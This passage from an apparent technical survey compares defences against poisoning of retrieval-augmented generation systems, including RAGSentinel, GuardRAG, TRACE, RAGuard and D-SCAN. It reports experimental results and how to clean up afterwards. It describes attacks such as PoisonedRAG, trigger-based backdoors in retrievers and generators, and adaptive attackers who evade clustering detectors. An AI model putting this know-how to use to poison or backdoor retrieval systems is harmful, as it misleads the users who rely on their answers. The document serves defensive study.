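Next, RAGSentinel finds the geometric median of these vectors, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A minority can't pull this point far from the majority. If three honest documents are at position 0 on a line and two poisoned ones are at 10, the mean is 4 but the median is 0. RAGSentinel scores each document by how much its direction differs from the median's and from those of its nearest neighbours. It then removes outliers and keeps at most half of the documents, rounded up, so at most three of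 five.

Quan and colleagues prove that the remaining documents contain no poison if several conditions hold. Poisoned documents must be a minority, so at most two of five. They must also be clearly separated from the honest ones. Let $D$ be the distance between the average change caused by honest documents and the average caused by poisoned ones, after the shortening step. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two honest documents, and $k'$ the number of poisoned documents. One of the theorem's conditions then implies

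$$D > \frac{k^2}{k'(k-2k')}\,\Delta$$

With five documents, the guarantee requires $D$ to be more than 8.3 times $\Delta$ if one is poisoned and more than 12.5 times if two are. If three are poisoned, the unpoisoned documents are no longer a majority and the guarantee doesn't apply. Even with one poisoned document, the others would have to be almost interchangeable to meet the requirement, so the theorem probably covers few real result lists.

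The experiments are better evidence that the method works. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with ten retrieved documents, one of them from the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. TrustRAG, another defence in the comparison, also draws on the model's own knowledge.

| Defence | Natural Questions: correct with no attack | Natural Questions: attack success | HotpotQA: correct with no attack | HotpotQA: attack success |
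|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 38% | 76% | 51% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 6% | 55% | 23% |
| TrustRAG | 81% | 9% | 71% | 19% |
| RAGSentinel | 71% | 3% | 61% | 6% |

RAGSentinel blocked the most attacks, but it discards at least half of the retrieved documents even when none are poisoned. On HotpotQA, this lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points without an attack and raised it by 17 points with one. In this set-up, the defence would increase the number of correct answers only if more than about 47% of queries retrieved poison. It could be worthwhile at a lower rate if an attacker's chosen answer does more harm than an ordinary mistake. The trade-off was better with Mistral 7B, where accuracy without an attack fell only from 73% to 68%. An operator might prefer to use RAGSentinel only on result lists that another check, such as demand detection, has flagged.

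RAGSentinel took about one second per Natural Questions query, compared with 3.2 seconds for RobustRAG and half a second with no defence. Attackers who knew how it worked raised their success rate only slightly, to 11% on HotpotQA. But these attackers couldn't query the surrogate encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave open what an attacker with that access could do.

### Removing groups that agree too closely

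GuardRAG treats close agreement among retrieved documents as a sign of an attack. Like CleanBase, which scans a corpus for near-copies, it assumes that documents planted for one goal resemble one another more than legitimate ones do. But GuardRAG examines only the results for the current query, and it still works when poisoned documents outnumber legitimate ones.

The system retrieves ten documents instead of five, removes near-duplicates, and groups the rest by similarity. GuardRAG then scores each group of three or more. If $n$ is the number of documents in the group, $r$ the similarity between its centre and the query, and $\sigma$ the documents' average distance from that centre, the score is essentially

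$$S = \frac{r \,\log(n+1)}{\sigma}$$

GuardRAG scores groups of retrieved documents, giving higher scores to large, tight groups close to the query, and deletes the group with the highest score. With five black-box PoisonedRAG texts per question, the attack then succeeded on an average of 4% of HotpotQA questions, 1% of Natural Questions and 8% of MS MARCO questions across six generators. The method needs no extra calls to the generator. Retrieving more documents before deleting the suspicious group can improve accuracy. On HotpotQA with three poisoned texts, accuracy was 60% when GuardRAG started from the top five documents and 86% when it started from ten.

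Attackers who knew about the defence did better. Dividing the five texts into groups of three and two hardly helped, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time. When the attacker wrote fifteen texts and used feedback from GuardRAG to choose five that were less alike, the success rate rose to 23%.

Honest documents can also agree closely. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean corpus, GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 documents per query, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. This would be particularly harmful if several honest documents contradicted one planted by MIRAGE, because GuardRAG might delete the honest group and leave the false document. RAGSentinel, which assumes that most retrieved documents are honest, would be more likely to keep the honest group.

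TRACE looks for agreement in the words that influence the generator. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, start from the phrase "Yes, the answer is:" and calculate how much each token in a document affects the probability that the model writes it. For a token with embedding $x_i$ and the phrase $y$, the influence is

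$$I(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \rVert$$

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase recurs in enough documents, TRACE repeats the calculation with it as the target. It then raises an alert if the same influential words recur.

With five PoisonedRAG texts per question and a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and identified part of the attacker's answer in 81% of cases. It also raised false alarms for 13% of clean queries, which would be about 130 a day on a service with 1,000 daily queries, far too many for a person to investigate. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% in a test of 17 questions for which at least three unpoisoned passages supported the same answer.

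The balanced setting raises an alert only if a phrase recurs in four of the five documents, so one MIRAGE or Phantom document can't cause an alert unless unpoisoned documents repeat its influential words. Several UniC-RAG texts with the same link might cause one, but Chen and colleagues tested only PoisonedRAG.

### Watching how the generator responds

A single poisoned document can reveal itself by changing the answer. The filter in Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), *RAGuard*, generates an answer from all the documents, then generates another with each document left out in turn. If $s_i$ is the similarity between the original answer and the one without document $i$, and $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when that document is gone, the document's score is

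$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + 0.5\,\max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

The filter scores each document by how much the answer changes when that document is left out, then removes the one with the highest score. If a single planted report makes the model name the wrong chief executive, leaving it out changes the name, so the report gets a high score. But if two planted reports give the same false name, leaving out either one doesn't change the answer, and both get low scores. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose repeating the process after each removal, but they haven't measured whether that helps.

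On Natural Questions with a 10% poisoning rate, the filter reduced attack success from 10.1% to zero, while training the retriever to rank poisoned text lower reduced it only to 7.2%. The filter's true rate could still be above zero, because each test condition had only 33 to 190 queries that could be attacked. No successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, and none in 190 with up to about 1.6%. The test was also limited to poisoned texts that were simple rewrites of correct documents, with at most one among the five documents retrieved for each query.

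With five documents, the filter needs six generator calls instead of one. It can also remove the only document that contains the correct answer, because omitting that document would also change the answer.

The uncertainty term may contribute less than Kumar and colleagues expect. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that PoisonedRAG made Llama 3.1 8B more confident on average. Removing a poisoned document would then make the model less certain, so $\Delta H_i$ would be negative and add nothing to the score. Detection would depend entirely on the change in the answer.

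Ren and colleagues instead look at attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its context. Their detector, D-SCAN, adds up the attention each document receives while the model writes and adjusts for the document's length. If document $i$ gets a share $w_i$ of the total, the spread of attention is

$$H = -\sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

Five documents with equal shares give a value of 1.61. If two documents get 40% each and the other three split the rest equally, the value falls to 1.27. Ren and colleagues found lower values when two of the five documents came from PoisonedRAG. They trained a simple classifier on this measure and similar ones.

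On three sets of questions, D-SCAN's AUC was 0.83 to 0.93 when the model answered each question ten times, and 0.80 to 0.88 when it answered once. Simply prompting a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge the context gave an AUC of 0.79 to 0.85, so D-SCAN was only slightly better when it used one answer. Larger Qwen models were worse at judging the context, but all of these Qwen models are now old.

D-SCAN can detect an attack even when the false claim doesn't change the answer, which RAGuard's filter would miss. But the questions in all three sets require several documents, so attention should normally be spread across them. If only one honest document answers a question, the model might concentrate on that document too. The operator also needs the model's attention weights, which companies selling access to closed models don't normally provide.

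The next table compares the attacks in the main tests and the extra work each method requires.

| Method | Poisoned documents | Attacks tested | Extra work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGSentinel | Usually 1 of 10 | PoisonedRAG, injected instructions, Adversarial Decoding | 11 runs of a separate encoder for ten documents |
| GuardRAG | 3 or 5 in a pool of 10 | PoisonedRAG, POISONCRAFT | Embedding and clustering ten documents |
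| TRACE | Up to 5 of 5 | PoisonedRAG | Gradient calculations, taking about 1 to 9 seconds |
| RAGuard | At most 1 of 5 | False rewrites of correct documents | Five extra generator calls |
| D-SCAN | 2 of 5 | PoisonedRAG | Reading attention weights and running a small classifier |

These tests all used poison made for particular questions, so they don't show how well the methods would work against trigger-based or universal attacks. In principle, a trigger should be less of a problem after retrieval than in a corpus scan, because the user's query has already retrieved the document and the defender can examine it without knowing which word was the trigger. UniC-RAG would be harder for RAGuard to handle if several texts with the same instruction were retrieved together, though GuardRAG might detect the group.

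Geng and colleagues tested UniC-RAG against InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the retrieved texts support an answer. The attack still made the system refuse 70% of HotpotQA queries, compared with at least 85% without the defence.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a user reports a wrong answer, checking its citations may not reveal the poisoned document. In MIRAGE's attack on single biomedical facts, 593 answers contained the false claim, but the model cited the planted document in only 534 trials. At least about 10% of the false answers therefore did not cite the planted document. When the attack covered whole documents, the share was at least 46%.

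RAGForensics uses the question and the suspected wrong answer to search for the text responsible. It gives retrieved texts to a language model and prompts it to identify those that support the wrong answer. When Chen and colleagues tested RAGForensics against PoisonedRAG with three generators in the TRACE paper, it detected the attack for 85% to 99% of questions and took 5 to 17 seconds per question. TRACE was faster and, at a sensitive setting, usually detected slightly more attacks. TRACE also doesn't need the wrong answer as input, so an operator could use it to find a suspicious answer and then use RAGForensics to look for the source.

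RAGOrigin, another tracing method, scores each candidate text by its retrieval rank, its similarity to the question and its influence on the answer. It then uses clustering to separate the texts most likely to be responsible. Both methods depend on someone suspecting the answer, and a fluent false claim is less likely to raise suspicion than an insult or a strange link.

### Removing the document and correcting its effects

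Deleting a hub can repair many answers at once. On a service with 1,000 queries a day, deleting a hub with 20% exposure removes it from the context of 200 queries a day. An attacker who targets 200 different questions with PoisonedRAG plants five texts for each, so the operator might have to find 1,000 documents to achieve the same result.

Deleting one poisoned text may not be enough if the attacker planted several that each match many queries. In UniC-RAG, texts built for one group of queries are often retrieved for others, so another planted text can replace the deleted one in the results. The operator should rerun the affected queries after each deletion and keep deleting until no planted text appears.

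The operator can then search the query log for earlier queries that retrieved the document. For the hub above, a month of traffic would include about 6,000 of them. Not all of the answers to these queries will be wrong, so the operator can regenerate each answer without the document and have people read only those whose meaning changes. If the log doesn't list retrieved documents, the operator has to rerun old queries on a copy of the corpus saved before the deletion.

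This list of queries can also reveal a trigger. If nearly every query that retrieved a document mentions Netflix, even though the document has little to do with the company, "Netflix" is probably the trigger. The operator can then add the word to unrelated queries to look for other documents that the same attacker planted.

Copies and derived text are harder to clean up. Tran and colleagues describe BRRA, an attack that plants biased documents and then adds the system's biased answers to the corpus as new documents. An employee could accidentally do something similar by pasting a false answer into a report that the system later indexes, and deleting the original document would leave the report in place. Deleting a file also may not immediately remove its content from the search system. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft 365 Copilot revealed text from a confidential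 document that had supposedly been deleted.

Deleting all the documents or memory records planted by Phantom or AgentPoison stops those attacks, but deletion can't repair a backdoor in a model. If an operator deletes TrojanRAG's false passages and keeps the retriever, the attacker can plant new passages that match what the retriever learned, and the same trigger will retrieve them.

If the backdoor is in the generator, there may be no poisoned document to delete. The data-extraction attack uses only genuine company files, so the operator has to replace the model or train the behaviour out of it. BALD's trigger is a feature of the retrieved text, so deleting that text stops the immediate problem, but any later document with the same feature could activate the backdoor again.

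Replacing a compromised retriever takes more work than replacing a generator. A new retriever generally embeds texts differently from the old one, so the operator has to re-embed the entire corpus. The operator should also remove the attacker's passages, because a fluent false passage may still match some queries on the new retriever without any trigger.
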